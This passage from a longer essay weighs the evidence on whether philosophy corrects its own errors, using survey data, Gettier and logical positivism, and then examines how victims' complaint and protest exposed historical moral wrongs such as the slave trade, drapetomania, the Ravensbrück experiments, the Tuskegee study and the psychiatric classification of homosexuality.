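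Carlsmith doubts that our idealised selves can serve as the authority on what we ought to value. He thinks we sometimes have to decide what to care about rather than try to discover it. On his view, the clearest mistakes left are practical ones. Alfred, for example, wants his puppy to be happy but doesn't know that aliens built it as a robot with no feelings. His error is factual, and he might never discover it either.

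The table shows how the argument fares if each view is true.

| View | What an unnoticed error would be | What survives of the argument |
|---|---|---|
| Error theory | The belief that anything is right or wrong at all | It applies to that one belief, but no particular wrong goes unnoticed |
| Simple relativism | A mistake about which norms a society accepts, or what they imply | It fails for basic norms; a survey or better information could expose many of the remaining mistakes |
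| Expressivism (Blackburn) | An attitude the person would give up after improvements that never happen | It applies to attitudes like these; philosophers dispute whether people can make sense of fundamental error in their own case |
| Humean constructivism (Street) | A judgment that conflicts with the person's other values in a way they haven't worked out | It applies to people whose values conflict, but not to a coherent Caligula, who makes no error |
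| Kantian constructivism (Korsgaard) | A failure to see what being an agent commits everyone to | Most of it survives, since a whole society could miss the same implication |

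## Whether philosophy has a record of finding its own errors

Philosophers spend much of their careers criticizing each other's arguments, and a young philosopher can build a reputation by finding a flaw in a famous one. If this criticism exposes errors, philosophers should abandon false answers, and their views should converge over the centuries.

Agreement is an imperfect sign of truth, though. Rapaport (1982), in *Unsolvable Problems and Philosophical Progress*, points out that people can reject a correct answer and accept a false one. Geologists long dismissed Alfred Wegener's theory that continents move, and physicists long accepted Newton's mechanics as exactly true. Lasting disagreement is more informative, since it means criticism has not yet corrected whoever is wrong.

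### The case against convergence

Eric Dietrich takes the most extreme position, that philosophy makes no progress. In *There Is No Progress in Philosophy* (2011), he imagines Aristotle visiting a modern university. In a physics lecture, Aristotle learns that a feather and an iron ball fall at the same rate in a vacuum, and he eventually faints. He then follows a metaphysics class easily and raises his hand to correct the professor. Dietrich also notes that physicists learn relativity from modern textbooks and, because they accept the theory, needn't argue over what Einstein wrote in 1905, whereas philosophers still argue over what Mill wrote.

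Dietrich doesn't think philosophers are more stubborn than scientists. Einstein apparently died believing that quantum mechanics was wrong, but younger physicists accepted it. Dietrich thinks younger philosophers never come to agree on a theory in this way. He counts a theory as progress only if philosophers widely agree that it is true, so he doesn't count new concepts or the rejection of bad theories.

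In *Why Isn't There More Progress in Philosophy?* (2014), David Chalmers defends the more moderate claim that philosophy has made some progress, but much less than mathematics, physics, chemistry and biology. He measures progress over a period by how much agreement on the correct answers grows, for questions that people considered big at the start. The starting date matters because the questions people call big today are mostly ones they still disagree about.

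Some of David Chalmers's evidence comes from comparing two lists of problems. David Hilbert set mathematicians 23 problems in 1900, and they have clearly solved about ten and partly solved seven. Bertrand Russell published *The Problems of Philosophy* in 1912, and philosophers haven't reached universal agreement on any of the problems in it. The comparison is a little unfair, since Hilbert thought a good problem should be difficult but not inaccessible, while Russell warned his readers that the deepest questions might be insoluble. But this difference is unlikely to explain the whole gap.

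Chalmers explains the difference by how easily people can deny a premise. Mathematicians argue from axioms and scientists from observations, and both are hard to reject. Philosophical arguments nearly always include a premise that an opponent can reject without much difficulty. Someone who dislikes the conclusion works backwards to a premise they can reject, and learns what else they must then believe. Repaired versions of a theory replace crude ones. Criticism has therefore exposed many errors in particular versions of utilitarianism, for example, without showing whether utilitarianism itself is mistaken.

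### What philosophers believe

The best data on agreement among philosophers come from *Philosophers on Philosophy* (Bourget and Chalmers 2023), which reports a survey from late 2020. Bourget and Chalmers invited 7,685 people, mostly in English-speaking countries, and 1,785 (23 percent) completed the survey. To measure change since their first survey in 2009, they looked separately at 100 departments similar to the 99 they had used then. In that group, 648 of 2,407 people responded (27 percent), compared with 931 (about 47 percent) in 2009.

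The table gives the percentage who accepted or leaned towards each answer.

| Answer | All respondents, 2020 | Comparable departments, 2009 | Comparable departments, 2020 |
|---|---|---|---|
| The mind is physical | 51.9 | 56.5 | 57.4 |
| Free will is compatible with determinism | 59.2 | 59.1 | 62.8 |
| There is no god | 66.9 | 72.8 | 74.2 |
| Moral realism | 62.1 | 56.4 | 59.9 |
| Moral anti-realism | 26.1 | 27.7 | 25.8 |
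| Deontology only | 19.7 | 25.9 | 22.5 |
| Consequentialism only | 21.4 | 23.6 | 21.3 |
| Virtue ethics only | 25.0 | 18.2 | 18.2 |
| Divert the vehicle in the trolley problem | 63.4 | 68.2 | 66.2 |

The first column leaves out people who skipped a question or didn't know the issue, but the other two include them in the total, so only those two can be compared.

Consequentialists judge acts by their results, deontologists think some acts are wrong even when they have the best results, and virtue ethicists start from good character. About 66 percent of survey respondents chose exactly one of the three. If the theories are real rivals, at most one group is right, and the largest is 25 percent of respondents. At least 41 percent of respondents, or 62 percent of those who chose one theory, are then wrong about the central question of moral theory, but the survey doesn't show which ones. Some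 philosophers think the theories can be combined and would dispute this calculation.

Changes since 2009 were small. With samples of this size, chance alone could produce a shift of four or five points, and the drop in the response rate adds further doubt. Support for moral realism rose by 3.5 points. Even if that rise were real and continued at the same pace, it would take until about 2130 for 95 percent of these philosophers to be realists. Support for classical logic fell the most, from 52 to 40 percent, but support for its rivals rose by less than two points. Most of the drop was matched by an increase in people who gave some other answer, chose more than one, or skipped the question.

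Among people who answered both surveys, most shifts were under two points. Bourget and Chalmers think this tends to confirm the impression that philosophers rarely change their minds. But these are net figures, so if twenty realists and twenty anti-realists had swapped sides, the shift would be zero.

We might expect specialists to see errors that others miss. Of the specialists in philosophy of religion who picked a side, 78 percent were theists, compared with 17 percent of other philosophers. The specialists may know better arguments, or believers may be more likely to take up the subject. The survey can't separate these explanations, so it doesn't show whether other philosophers should defer to the specialists.

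Some philosophers draw a bleaker conclusion, which *Epistemic progress despite systematic disagreement* calls reliability pessimism. They argue that so much disagreement is best explained by many philosophers being unreliable, and that because nobody can tell which ones are reliable, nobody's philosophical judgments are justified. The evidence does not require this conclusion. Chalmers allows that one person can know the answer to a question from a good argument that others wrongly reject, although the profession as a whole would not then know it.

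### What the optimists count

Daniel Stoljar argued in a 2017 book that philosophy has made progress on all or reasonably many of its big questions. He thinks pessimists mistake a lasting topic for a lasting question. Descartes, for instance, asked whether a mind could be a body, and he took a body to be something whose whole nature was to take up space. Physicists abandoned that idea of matter long ago, so his question, as he meant it, is closed. Philosophers who argue about mind and body today are addressing a successor to it.

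This is a fair criticism of Dietrich, who treats a shared subject as proof that nothing has happened. But physicists did most of the correcting in this example. Slezak (2018), in *Is There Progress in Philosophy?*, objects that Stoljar avoids the historical evidence, and argues that controversies in the philosophy of mind have stayed essentially the same since the seventeenth century. To decide between Stoljar and Slezak, we would need a way to tell a new question from an old one restated in modern vocabulary, and philosophers disagree about that too.

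Other optimists lower the standard or don't require agreement at all. Bryan Frances finds extensive agreement among philosophers once we look beyond the big questions. Herman Cappelen defends the view that philosophy has already answered all the big questions, even though philosophers don't agree on the answers. He could be right, since the correct answer to each may already have been published. But that wouldn't help anyone who accepts a wrong answer discover the error.

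Chalmers and his critics largely agree that philosophers do best at negative results, which show that a particular theory is false. These are the results that matter for finding errors.

### Gettier's counterexamples

The standard example of philosophy finding its own error is a three-page paper that Edmund Gettier published in 1963. At the time, many philosophers held that knowledge is justified true belief. In one of Gettier's cases, Smith and Jones have applied for the same job. Smith has strong evidence that Jones will get it and that Jones has ten coins in his pocket, so he concludes that the man who will get the job has ten coins in his pocket. In fact Smith will get the job, and he happens to have ten coins in his pocket too. His belief is true and justified, but it seems wrong to say he knew it.

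This looks like refutation. The definition implied that Smith knew, readers judged that he didn't, and they could all see the conflict. Gettier was little known and published hardly anything else, so his prestige can't explain the effect. Roderick Chisholm, whose definition Gettier had attacked, spent years revising it, which people don't usually do in response to an objection they regard as a passing fashion.

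In *The Problems of Philosophy* (1912), Russell described a man who believes that the late Prime Minister's last name began with a B. The man is right, because the Prime Minister was Campbell-Bannerman, but he is thinking of Balfour, so Russell said his belief wasn't knowledge. The example drew far less attention than Gettier's did half a century later, partly because by then many more philosophers were trying to state exact definitions. An error can therefore persist after a counterexample has been published if nobody is looking for one. This error may also have been fairly recent, since Julien Dutant has argued that the supposedly ancient definition of knowledge was not widely held before the twentieth century.

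In Bourget and Chalmers's 2020 survey, 24 percent of those who answered the question still accepted or leaned towards the justified-true-belief analysis of knowledge, 32 percent preferred some other analysis, and 31 percent thought knowledge had none. Some of the 24 percent may have a stricter idea of justification, on which Smith's belief in Gettier's example wasn't justified. Others may agree with Brian Weatherson, who argued in 2003 that a simple and useful theory can be worth keeping even when it conflicts with our judgment about a few odd cases. The survey suggests that even a famous counterexample doesn't force philosophers to give up a theory.

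A counterexample is also weaker when people disagree about the case. Critics of consequentialism often use the Push version of the trolley problem, where the theory seems to favour pushing. In the survey, 56 percent said not to push, but 22 percent said to push, and for them the case isn't a counterexample.

### The decline of logical positivism

The logical positivists, a movement centred on Vienna in the 1920s and 1930s, held that a sentence is meaningful only if it is true or false by definition or if observation could count for or against it. A. J. Ayer brought the view to English readers in *Language, Truth and Logic* (1936), where he concluded that metaphysics was nonsense and that moral judgments merely expressed feelings. By the late 1960s hardly anyone called themselves a positivist, and Ayer later said in a television interview that nearly all of logical positivism had been false.

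Critics refuted at least one part of it outright. Ayer had proposed that a sentence is verifiable if, together with some other premises, it implies an observation that those premises don't imply alone. The trouble, as he admitted in the second edition, is this:

1. Take any piece of nonsense, such as "the Absolute is lazy".
2. Add the premise "if the Absolute is lazy, this is white".
3. Together they imply "this is white", an observation.
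4. The added premise alone doesn't imply it.
5. So "the Absolute is lazy" is verifiable, and by the same trick so is every other sentence.

Ayer tried to repair his definition of verifiability in 1946. Three years later the logician Alonzo Church proved that the new version counted every statement, or else its negation, as verifiable. The flaw was logical, so people could recognize it without sharing an intuition.

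The best-known objection is less decisive. Critics said the positivists' principle is neither true by definition nor verifiable by observation, so it is meaningless by its own standard. Positivists could answer that they were recommending a way to use the word "meaningful", and that a recommendation doesn't have to be verifiable. Such a recommendation is hard to refute, though people can lose interest in it.

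W. V. Quine's attack on the distinction between truths of definition and truths of fact also gets much of the credit for the movement's fall. Yet in the 2020 survey, 62.5 percent of philosophers accepted that distinction and 26 percent rejected it. If the majority is right, Quine's argument doesn't justify abandoning positivism, even if it helped cause its decline. The Vienna group had also broken up. A former student murdered its leader, Moritz Schlick, in 1936, and most of the group fled the Nazis. But its ideas flourished for a while in America, so exile can't be the whole explanation.

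The principle probably lost support partly because arguments refuted each exact statement of it, and partly because, after enough failures, younger philosophers stopped trying to write another. Stopping was reasonable, but it doesn't prove that no version could succeed. In the survey, eighty respondents still identified with Rudolf Carnap, a leading positivist, more than identified with Plato.

A theory can also fall out of favour without anyone refuting it. Moral philosophers in the English-speaking world mostly neglected virtue ethics until Elizabeth Anscombe and others revived it from the 1950s. Virtue ethics is now the most popular answer to the survey's question about moral theories. Either the neglect was a mistake or the revival is, but neither has had effects outside philosophy that would show which.

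### Williamson's view that philosophy is a science

Timothy Williamson, a former professor of logic at Oxford, thinks people exaggerate how unusual philosophy is, according to *Automating philosophy if Timothy Williamson is correct*, a 2026 online essay. He considers philosophy a science, though like mathematics not a natural one, and thinks it differs from the other sciences no more than they differ from each other. Theoretical physics, in his view, may be closer to philosophy than to experimental physics. He thinks philosophers seek knowledge and acquire it gradually, through the work of thousands of people, most of them not geniuses. Chalmers reports and accepts Williamson's claim that philosophers knew much more in 2004 than in 1964, but adds that most of the new knowledge concerns smaller questions.

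Williamson usually argues that a supposed difference between philosophy and science misdescribes one of them or is minor. Philosophy's lack of experiments, for example, doesn't set it apart, because mathematicians don't need experiments either.

According to the essay, if the methods of philosophy and science largely overlap, then AI systems that can do natural and formal science should also be able to do philosophy. And if progress comes in small steps, many copies of a system could work on different parts of a problem at once. The author nevertheless leans towards the view of Wei Dai, who doubts that the same methods would happen to work equally well for philosophy and science. A reply under the essay adds that mathematics has formal logic and science has at least a rough formal model of learning from evidence, while philosophy has nothing comparable.

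Even if Williamson is right about methods, the conclusion about automation could still be wrong. Dividing work among thousands of researchers, human or artificial, produces knowledge only if someone can discard the bad contributions. Mathematicians can check a proof line by line. Philosophers can sometimes do this too, as Church's result and Arrhenius's theorems about population ethics show, but their disputes are usually about which premises to accept.

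Newcomb's problem, which another reader of the essay mentions, shows that philosophers can agree about which choice leaves people richer and still disagree about whether ending up poorer means you chose badly. A very accurate predictor puts a million dollars in a closed box if it expects you to take only that box, and nothing if it expects you also to take an open box containing a thousand dollars. Philosophers on both sides accept that people who take only the closed box end up much richer on average. Yet in the survey more philosophers said they would take both boxes (39 percent) than one (31 percent), because the money is already in the closed box or not when you choose, so taking both always adds a thousand dollars.

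### Questions that leave philosophy

Russell explained the poor record differently. He wrote that once people can reach definite knowledge about a subject, it stops being called philosophy and becomes a separate science. Newton called his great work the mathematical principles of natural philosophy, and psychology separated from philosophy much later.

If that is right, any count of philosophy's successes is biased. Suppose philosophers began with twenty questions and settled eight, each of which then became a science. The true record is eight out of twenty, but anyone who surveyed what is still called philosophy would find none of the remaining twelve settled.

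Chalmers replies that we can measure progress from 1809 or 1909, after physics had separated from philosophy. Psychology, logic, linguistics and economics separated later, but he thinks they took only a small share of the big questions with them. He also argues that anyone who attributes the lack of progress to these departures already accepts that the remaining questions show little convergence, and is explaining why.

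The second reply matters more for detecting errors. A question generally leaves philosophy because someone has found a way to test answers to it, such as an experiment or a calculation. Eight such successes would be very little evidence about the twelve questions for which nobody has found a test. Ethics has remained part of philosophy. Economists and psychologists now study what people want and what makes their lives go well or badly, but they have not taken over the question of whose lives should count.

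Philosophers do now agree about some moral questions, such as whether slavery is wrong, but Dietrich gives them little credit for it. He argues that political leaders and activists changed people's minds and philosophers had to catch up. Even the consequentialists in his own department, he says, can't agree on why slavery is wrong. He is a bit hard on his profession, since the Scottish philosopher Francis Hutcheson attacked hereditary slavery decades before Britain had an organised campaign against it. But Aristotle had argued in the *Politics* that some people are slaves by nature, and although scholars could examine and criticise that argument for centuries, Juan Ginés de Sepúlveda was still using it in 1550, at a debate in Valladolid, to defend the Spanish conquest of the Americas. His opponent, the friar Bartolomé de las Casas, had spent decades in the colonies and had seen what was being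 done there.

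## How suffering, testimony and protest exposed past moral errors

The judges at Valladolid listened for days to two Spaniards arguing about the conquest of the Americas, and heard from none of the people Spain had conquered. One of the two, Las Casas, could describe what he had seen, but the conquered people knew much more about what had been done to them. Mistreated people often know that something is wrong long before any philosopher does. When they speak out, run away or revolt, other people can observe it, and several of the best-known moral corrections began this way.

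Complaint exposes an error only if all of these things happen:

1. Someone feels a harm.
2. They understand it as a wrong, rather than as bad luck or the way of the world.
3. They voice it, in words or by resisting.
4. People with influence hear about it.
5. Those people believe it.
6. Someone with the power to change the practice acts.

If each of the six steps succeeds 80 percent of the time once the earlier ones have, all six succeed with probability 0.8⁶ ≈ 0.26. Nearly three-quarters of wrongs would then go uncorrected, even in these fairly favourable conditions. The people responsible can also lower the odds, because victims, unlike cracks in a bridge, can be intimidated. A slaveholder could whip people who complained, forbid them to learn to write, or persuade others that they were ill.

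### The campaign against the British slave trade

British ships carried more than three million Africans into slavery before Parliament banned the trade in 1807. Historians estimate that captives rose up on as many as one voyage in ten. Captains responded by building barricades across the deck and hiring larger crews. They knew their captives hated what was happening to them, and they treated this as a business problem.

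In late 1781 the crew of the *Zong*, a Liverpool slave ship, threw more than 120 living captives into the sea, and later said that the ship was running out of water. The owners claimed £30 in insurance for each person killed, and in 1783 a London jury found in their favour. The court knew about the killings, but the case was about whether the insurers should pay. Olaudah Equiano, who had bought his freedom from slavery, took the news to the campaigner Granville Sharp. Sharp tried to have the crew prosecuted for murder, but nobody was ever tried.

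Sharp, Thomas Clarkson and ten others founded the Society for Effecting the Abolition of the Slave Trade in May 1787. The captives' suffering had been just as bad a generation earlier, and Brown, in *Making Sense of Moral Change*, an interview about his history of the movement, attributes the timing to the American Revolution and its aftermath.

Two former slaves, Ottobah Cugoano in 1787 and Equiano in 1789, published books that reached a wide public. Equiano's went through nine editions in his lifetime. Defenders of the slave trade disputed the facts. Robert Norris, a former slave-ship captain, told an official inquiry that crews perfumed the captives' quarters with frankincense and lime juice and encouraged singing and dancing. William Wilberforce, who led the campaign in Parliament, answered in 1789 that crews used the whip to make captives dance. He added that about one captive in eight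 died on the passage, and that deaths, at least, were reliable evidence.

Clarkson went through ships' muster rolls and found that about a fifth of the sailors on slaving voyages died too. Using this evidence was clever because it could persuade even a Member of Parliament who gave no weight to African lives.

In 1792 the public sent Parliament 519 petitions against the slave trade, with about 390,000 signatures. (Tam, in *Why Moral Reasoning is Insufficient for Moral Progress*, writes of millions of signatures, which fits only if the count includes later petitions against slavery itself.) The House of Commons voted that year to end the trade gradually, but the Lords stalled. War with France and the slave revolt in Saint-Domingue, now Haiti, then made reform look dangerous to many politicians, and the ban didn't pass until 1807, when the Commons backed it by 283 votes to 16.

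Slavery itself continued in the colonies. At Christmas 1831 as many as 60,000 enslaved people in Jamaica joined a strike that became a revolt, and the authorities executed more than 300 of them. In 1833 Parliament passed the Slavery Abolition Act, which provided £20 million in compensation to the slaveholders and nothing to the roughly 800,000 people they had enslaved.

### Running away as a disease

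American slaveholders often described the people they enslaved as contented, so they needed to explain why so many ran away. According to the Jim Crow Museum's *Drapetomania* (2005), the Louisiana physician Samuel Cartwright offered an explanation in a reputable medical journal in May 1851. His *Diseases and Peculiarities of the Negro Race* attributed running away to a disease of the mind, which he named drapetomania, from Greek words for a runaway and for madness. He thought planters could prevent most cases by following proper medical advice, which included whipping people who seemed sulky for no reason before they could run.

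Cartwright proposed a second diagnosis, dysaesthesia aethiopica, which he described as a dullness of mind and body, according to the American Psychiatric Association Foundation. He thought it explained why enslaved people broke tools and damaged crops. The philosopher Elizabeth Anderson lists the same behaviour as resistance, along with walking off the plantation without a pass and killing and eating the owner's pigs (Prindle Institute, *Learning from History with Elizabeth Anderson*, 2018).

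The diagnosis of drapetomania could stop escapes from counting as evidence that slaves were discontented. Suppose a slaveholder is 90 percent sure that his slaves are content, which is odds of 9 to 1. If discontented people are ten times as likely to escape as contented people, one escape should cut his odds to 9 to 10, or about 47 percent. But if he believes that contented people catch drapetomania and run just as often as discontented people do, he stays at 90 percent however many escape.

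PBS's *Diseases and Peculiarities of the Negro Race* calls Cartwright highly respected and widely published, but anyone willing to look could see the weakness in his idea. Frederick Law Olmsted, a Northern journalist, pointed out that white indentured servants had run away too, and suggested ironically that the disease might have come from Europe. Anderson similarly notes that enslaved people kept escaping to the North, while free Northern workers didn't travel south and ask to be enslaved.

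Cartwright was protecting a factual belief, since his mistake was about why people ran away. A slaveholder like the planter, who gave no weight to their hatred of slavery, would not have needed a diagnosis to explain their escapes.

### The Ravensbrück experiments and the Nuremberg Code

In 1942 and 1943, doctors at Ravensbrück, a Nazi concentration camp for women, cut open prisoners' legs and infected the wounds, partly to test sulfonamide drugs. Most of the victims, 74 women, were Polish. They protested to the camp commandant, and several smuggled out news of the experiments in letters home, using urine as invisible ink. The doctors kept operating, sometimes while guards held the women down.

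After the war, American judges at Nuremberg tried 23 people for medical crimes. Four of the Polish women testified, and an expert witness showed the court their scars. In August 1947 the judges convicted 16 defendants and sentenced seven of them to death. The judgment also set out ten principles for experiments on human beings, now known as the Nuremberg Code. The first requires the subject's voluntary consent.

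In 1931, Germany's Interior Ministry issued guidelines that required consent for experiments, sixteen years before the judges at the Nuremberg doctors' trial ruled that experimenters need it. The doctors on trial knew there were such rules but did not think they applied to the women imprisoned at Ravensbrück. The change between 1943 and 1947 was in who had the power to act. If Germany had won the war, any women who survived could have given the same testimony, but no court would have heard it.

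At the Nuremberg doctors' trial, the defence argued that American researchers had infected prisoners in Illinois with malaria. The Illinois prisoners had signed consent forms, but the uncomfortable comparison deserved more attention than it got. Jay Katz, a psychiatrist who taught law at Yale, later said that his profession had seen the Nuremberg Code as a good set of rules for barbarians that ordinary doctors didn't need.

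### The Tuskegee study

By the time of the Nuremberg judgment, the US Public Health Service had spent fifteen years observing untreated syphilis in Black men around Tuskegee, Alabama. The study began in 1932 with 399 men who had the disease and 201 who did not. The researchers told the men they were being treated for "bad blood" and gave them free meals and burial insurance. They performed painful spinal taps for research and described them to the men as a special free treatment. When penicillin became the standard cure in the 1940s, the researchers withheld it from the men.

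Here the complaint failed at the second step. The men felt ill, and some went blind or lost their minds, but they didn't know anyone was withholding a cure, so they had no reason to suspect a wrong.

Doctors elsewhere had the information, because the Tuskegee syphilis researchers had been publishing their results since 1936. In 1965 Irwin Schatz, a young heart specialist in Detroit, read one of the papers and wrote to say he was astounded that doctors would leave a potentially fatal disease untreated. The researcher who received his letter filed it with a note that she didn't plan to reply. Peter Buxtun, who traced venereal disease cases for the Public Health Service in San Francisco, complained in 1966 and again in 1968. A panel of doctors convened by his superiors in 1969 decided that the study should go on, although nobody had disputed Buxtun's facts.

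He eventually gave his documents to a reporter, and on 25 July 1972 Jean Heller of the Associated Press published the story. The government stopped the study within four months. By then at least 28 of the men had died of syphilis, and perhaps 100 more of its complications. In 1974 the government agreed to pay $10 million to settle a lawsuit, and Congress passed a law that led to ethics boards across the country reviewing research on people.

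### Homosexuality and the American Psychiatric Association

In 1952, the American Psychiatric Association listed homosexuality as a mental disorder in the first edition of its diagnostic manual. Many of its members based their view on gay people they had treated. Irving Bieber's influential 1962 study, for example, compared 106 gay men with 100 heterosexual men, all in psychoanalysis. Like Hogarth's personnel manager, who never saw how the people he rejected would have performed, these psychiatrists rarely saw gay people who did not want to consult a psychiatrist.

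In 1957 the psychologist Evelyn Hooker reported giving personality tests to 30 gay and 30 heterosexual men, none of them in therapy, whom she had matched for age, intelligence and education. Experts who read the results without knowing which men were gay rated two-thirds of each group as average or better in adjustment. When they tried to pick out the gay men, they did about as well as chance.

Gay people also complained directly, but some psychiatrists treated their complaints as confirming the diagnosis, as with drapetomania. Edmund Bergler, a psychoanalyst, had written in 1956 that gay men were "injustice collectors" who unconsciously provoked mistreatment so that they could complain about it.

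Gay activists disrupted the American Psychiatric Association's annual meeting in 1970 and returned in 1971. In 1972 they got a place on the programme for John Fryer, a gay psychiatrist, who wore a mask and a wig and spoke through a microphone that distorted his voice because he expected to lose his job if anyone recognised him. After his speech, psychiatrists could no longer assume that they had no gay colleagues who were doing well. Robert Spitzer, who was on the committee responsible for the association's diagnostic manual, which listed homosexuality as a disorder, then proposed that a condition should count as a disorder only if it regularly caused distress or impaired a person's functioning, and homosexuality by itself did neither.

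The trustees of the American Psychiatric Association voted on 15 December 1973 to remove homosexuality from its list of mental disorders, by 13 to 0 with two abstentions. Opponents forced a referendum of the members, who upheld the decision by 5,854 votes to 3,810. The association kept a diagnosis for people distressed by their own homosexuality and dropped the last version of it in 1987.

Critics complained that psychiatrists had settled a scientific question by voting. They were right that a vote is not evidence, but the strength of Hooker's results did not depend on how the vote went. The decision also depended on what should count as a disorder, a question that experiments could not settle.

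### Anderson's case for contention

Anderson thinks complaint and resistance can correct errors that argument leaves in place. In *The Social Epistemology of Morality* (2013), she calls this process contention, which includes argument, lawsuits, protest and revolution. She developed the idea in several lectures and papers about the end of slavery, including two lectures in 2014.

She argues that people who can impose their wishes on others without answering to them find it very hard to tell what is right from what they want. They can accept a sound moral principle and still misjudge how it applies. Condorcet, the French Enlightenment philosopher, believed that slavery and the subjection of women both violated human rights. He wanted women to have equal rights at once, but he recommended a gradual end to slavery that would have kept many people enslaved for decades. He imagined that sudden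 freedom would bring revenge and economic ruin.

More argument may not correct a moral error. *The Quest for Free Labor* (Anderson, 2014) describes William Henry Brisbane, a Baptist minister and slaveholder in South Carolina who edited a proslavery paper. In 1835 he read an attack on slavery in a textbook and found that he couldn't refute it without giving up his republican principles, but he went on defending slavery.

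Contention, such as escapes and strikes, is supposed to help expose moral errors by stopping the powerful from carrying on as before, so that they have to think about claims they would otherwise have ignored. It also provides evidence, since masters who say their slaves are happy have to explain why some escape. Resistance also shows what people can do. Black soldiers who fought for their freedom made it much harder to claim that Black people were unfit to be free.

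Anderson compares this to a double-blind drug trial, in which neither doctors nor patients know who is getting the drug. The procedure doesn't guarantee a true result, but it removes a known source of bias, so we should trust the result more. In *Pragmatism and Moral Progress* (2023), Anderson adds that judging the process lets us call a change progress without assuming that our present views are right.

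She also wants the people affected to help interpret the results of social change. In Tam's retelling of one of Anderson's cases, white observers after emancipation saw that plantation output had fallen and that freed people refused to work the old hours, and concluded that they were lazy. In fact, the freed people were growing food for their families, recovering from injuries and avoiding work for their former masters.

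Brisbane is an awkward example for her because he changed his mind within a few years. He moved to Ohio and freed people he had owned. Argument seems to have played a large part in persuading him, though it worked slowly.

A harder problem is that oppressors can contend too. Eleven slaveholding states went to war in 1861, and a century later white Southerners organised mass resistance to desegregation. Anderson can reply that these protests came from the powerful and so defended their bias. But people without power can be wrong as well. A burglar in prison is under other people's power and may sincerely object to the law against burglary. Anderson holds that moral principles are ones that everybody could accept together, and the burglar's victims could hardly accept his. That is a good answer, but it doesn't depend on anyone having protested. Contention can show what people find intolerable,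 but we still have to work out whether they are right.

Tam accepts much of Anderson's account of power but thinks Anderson has misread the British campaign. Enslaved people in the colonies couldn't take part in it on equal terms, and Black campaigners such as Equiano and Cugoano were a small minority. Tam also argues that the British public had long known slavery was wrong. Even the trade's supporters in Parliament mostly talked about money and avoided the moral question. She thinks people went along with the trade because of shared expectations about what served the nation, until campaigners persuaded them that it disgraced Britain. In *The Honor Code*, the philosopher Kwame Anthony Appiah gives a related explanation, which The New York Review of Books summarises as a sudden change from old to new forms of honor.

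If Tam is right, the campaign got the British public to act on something they already believed, rather than showing them that they had made a moral mistake. Her objection is weaker when applied to the abolition of slavery itself, because the enslaved rose up in Jamaica in 1831, and within two years Parliament had voted to end slavery.

### Whether the corrected beliefs were moral or factual

The Tuskegee syphilis study is a clear example of how complaint can end a wrong without correcting the belief behind it. Newspaper readers who learned of the study in 1972 judged it by moral standards they already had. The researchers had known the facts all along, and the complaint succeeded without persuading people like John Heller, who ran the Public Health Service's venereal disease division during part of the study. Four years after the exposure, he said in an interview that the men had been "clinical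 material, not sick people".

The Ravensbrück women's testimony did not have to change the judges' values, because the judges already believed that doctors may not operate on people against their will. In the British campaign against the slave trade, Norris and Wilberforce argued about conditions on the ships, and Clarkson's figures on dead sailors required no change in anybody's values either. The psychiatrists' decision to stop classifying homosexuality as a disorder is a more mixed case, because they had to revise both their beliefs about gay people and their definition of a disorder.

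These cases therefore give only limited support to the idea that complaint corrects purely moral errors. Complaint works very well when the people with power share the victims' standards but lack the facts. The planter already has the facts and needs a reason to care about them. Hearing people speak for themselves may give him one, since it is harder to ignore the interests of someone who has just explained them. But this is a psychological claim, and historical cases aren't good evidence for it.

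In *Let's not get ahead of ourselves*, Rehren and Blunden (2024) criticise philosophers who credit moral reasoning with moral progress, but most of their argument also applies to testimony. Suppose that in a town of 1,000 people, 300 learn what happens on slave ships and 300 come to condemn the slave trade. These could be the same 300 people, or two groups with nobody in common. To show that learning the facts changed minds, historians would need to follow individuals, but they usually have only totals.

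They would also need to know which came first, since someone who has already turned against the trade is more likely to buy Equiano's book. A third factor, such as a religious revival, could also have made people both more curious about the trade and more inclined to condemn it. Rehren and Blunden don't claim that any of this happened. They conclude that we don't know whether moral reasoning causes moral progress, and the same caution seems right for testimony, at least where we have no record of how particular people changed their minds.

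### Whether economic interest ended the slave trade

Complaint may also have had little to do with abolition, and the slave trade may have ended when it stopped being profitable. The historian Eric Williams made the classic case for this view in *Capitalism and Slavery* (1944). He argued that the slave trade had helped finance Britain's industrial growth, that the sugar colonies declined after the American Revolution, and that British manufacturers then had less use for the protected trade that kept the planters rich. On his account, the humanitarians mattered, but they succeeded when economic interests were shifting in their favor.

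Seymour Drescher replied in *Econocide* (1977) that the colonies weren't declining. Their share of British trade was larger just before 1807 than in the early 1770s, and planters were still eager to buy slaves. On this view, abolition was a large economic sacrifice. The political scientists Chaim Kaufmann and Robert Pape estimated in 1999 that Britain's effort against the Atlantic slave trade, including the naval patrols, cost it nearly 2 percent of its national income a year for sixty years.

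Defenders of Eric Williams have pointed to a glut of sugar around 1806, which gave planters in the older colonies less reason to fight for new supplies of slaves. Abolitionists also deliberately framed their case in terms of national interest. In 1806 they got Parliament to ban British traders from supplying slaves to enemy and other foreign colonies, and they presented the ban largely as a war measure. It cut off a large part of the trade before the moral question came to the final vote.

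Drescher seems to have the stronger argument about decline, and Tam also denies that the 1807 bill passed because of national economic interest. But economic interest may still have determined how hard the planters' allies fought and when the campaign could win, even though the campaign was the reason there was a bill. The Dutch had an advanced commercial economy and slave colonies but no comparable popular movement, and they didn't free the slaves in their Caribbean colonies until 1863.

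People in power may also respond to complaint because ignoring it is risky, as in Railton's theory of discontent. For example, members of Parliament may have feared another revolt like Jamaica's without changing their minds about what they owed the people who had rebelled.

### The errors that nobody recorded

People eventually corrected the practice in all four cases, so these cases, like Evan Williams's list of past catastrophes, can't show how many errors nobody exposed. Suppose historians list 40 great moral errors that complaint exposed. The list would look the same whether complaint exposes 80 percent of such errors, which would mean there were about 50 in all, or 1 percent, which would mean there were about 4,000.

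Protest against slavery failed for centuries before it succeeded. Spartacus led a slave revolt in Italy in 73 BC, and enslaved East Africans in southern Iraq held out against the Abbasid caliphs from 869 to 883. Neither revolt led to a lasting movement against slavery. Brown argued on the 80,000 Hours podcast that enslaved people in many societies attacked slavery from time to time, but that moral campaigning against it lasted and succeeded only once, beginning in eighteenth-century Britain. If abolition had been inevitable, he would expect several independent movements, so that others could succeed where one failed.

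His argument is weaker for the period after 1787, because the British movement spread so widely that it may have kept independent ones from forming. But that can't explain the centuries before it, when enslaved people felt the harm, often understood it as a wrong, and voiced it at the risk of their lives.

The surviving record is also uneven because unsuccessful complaints leave fewer traces, particularly when the people complaining couldn't write and those who could didn't want to preserve what they said. In all four cases, the victims could speak and objected once they knew what was happening to them. Where victims can't speak, or say they are content, the exposure of an equally serious wrong could fail at the second or third step, and the wrong would never enter the record.

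## Errors whose victims cannot complain

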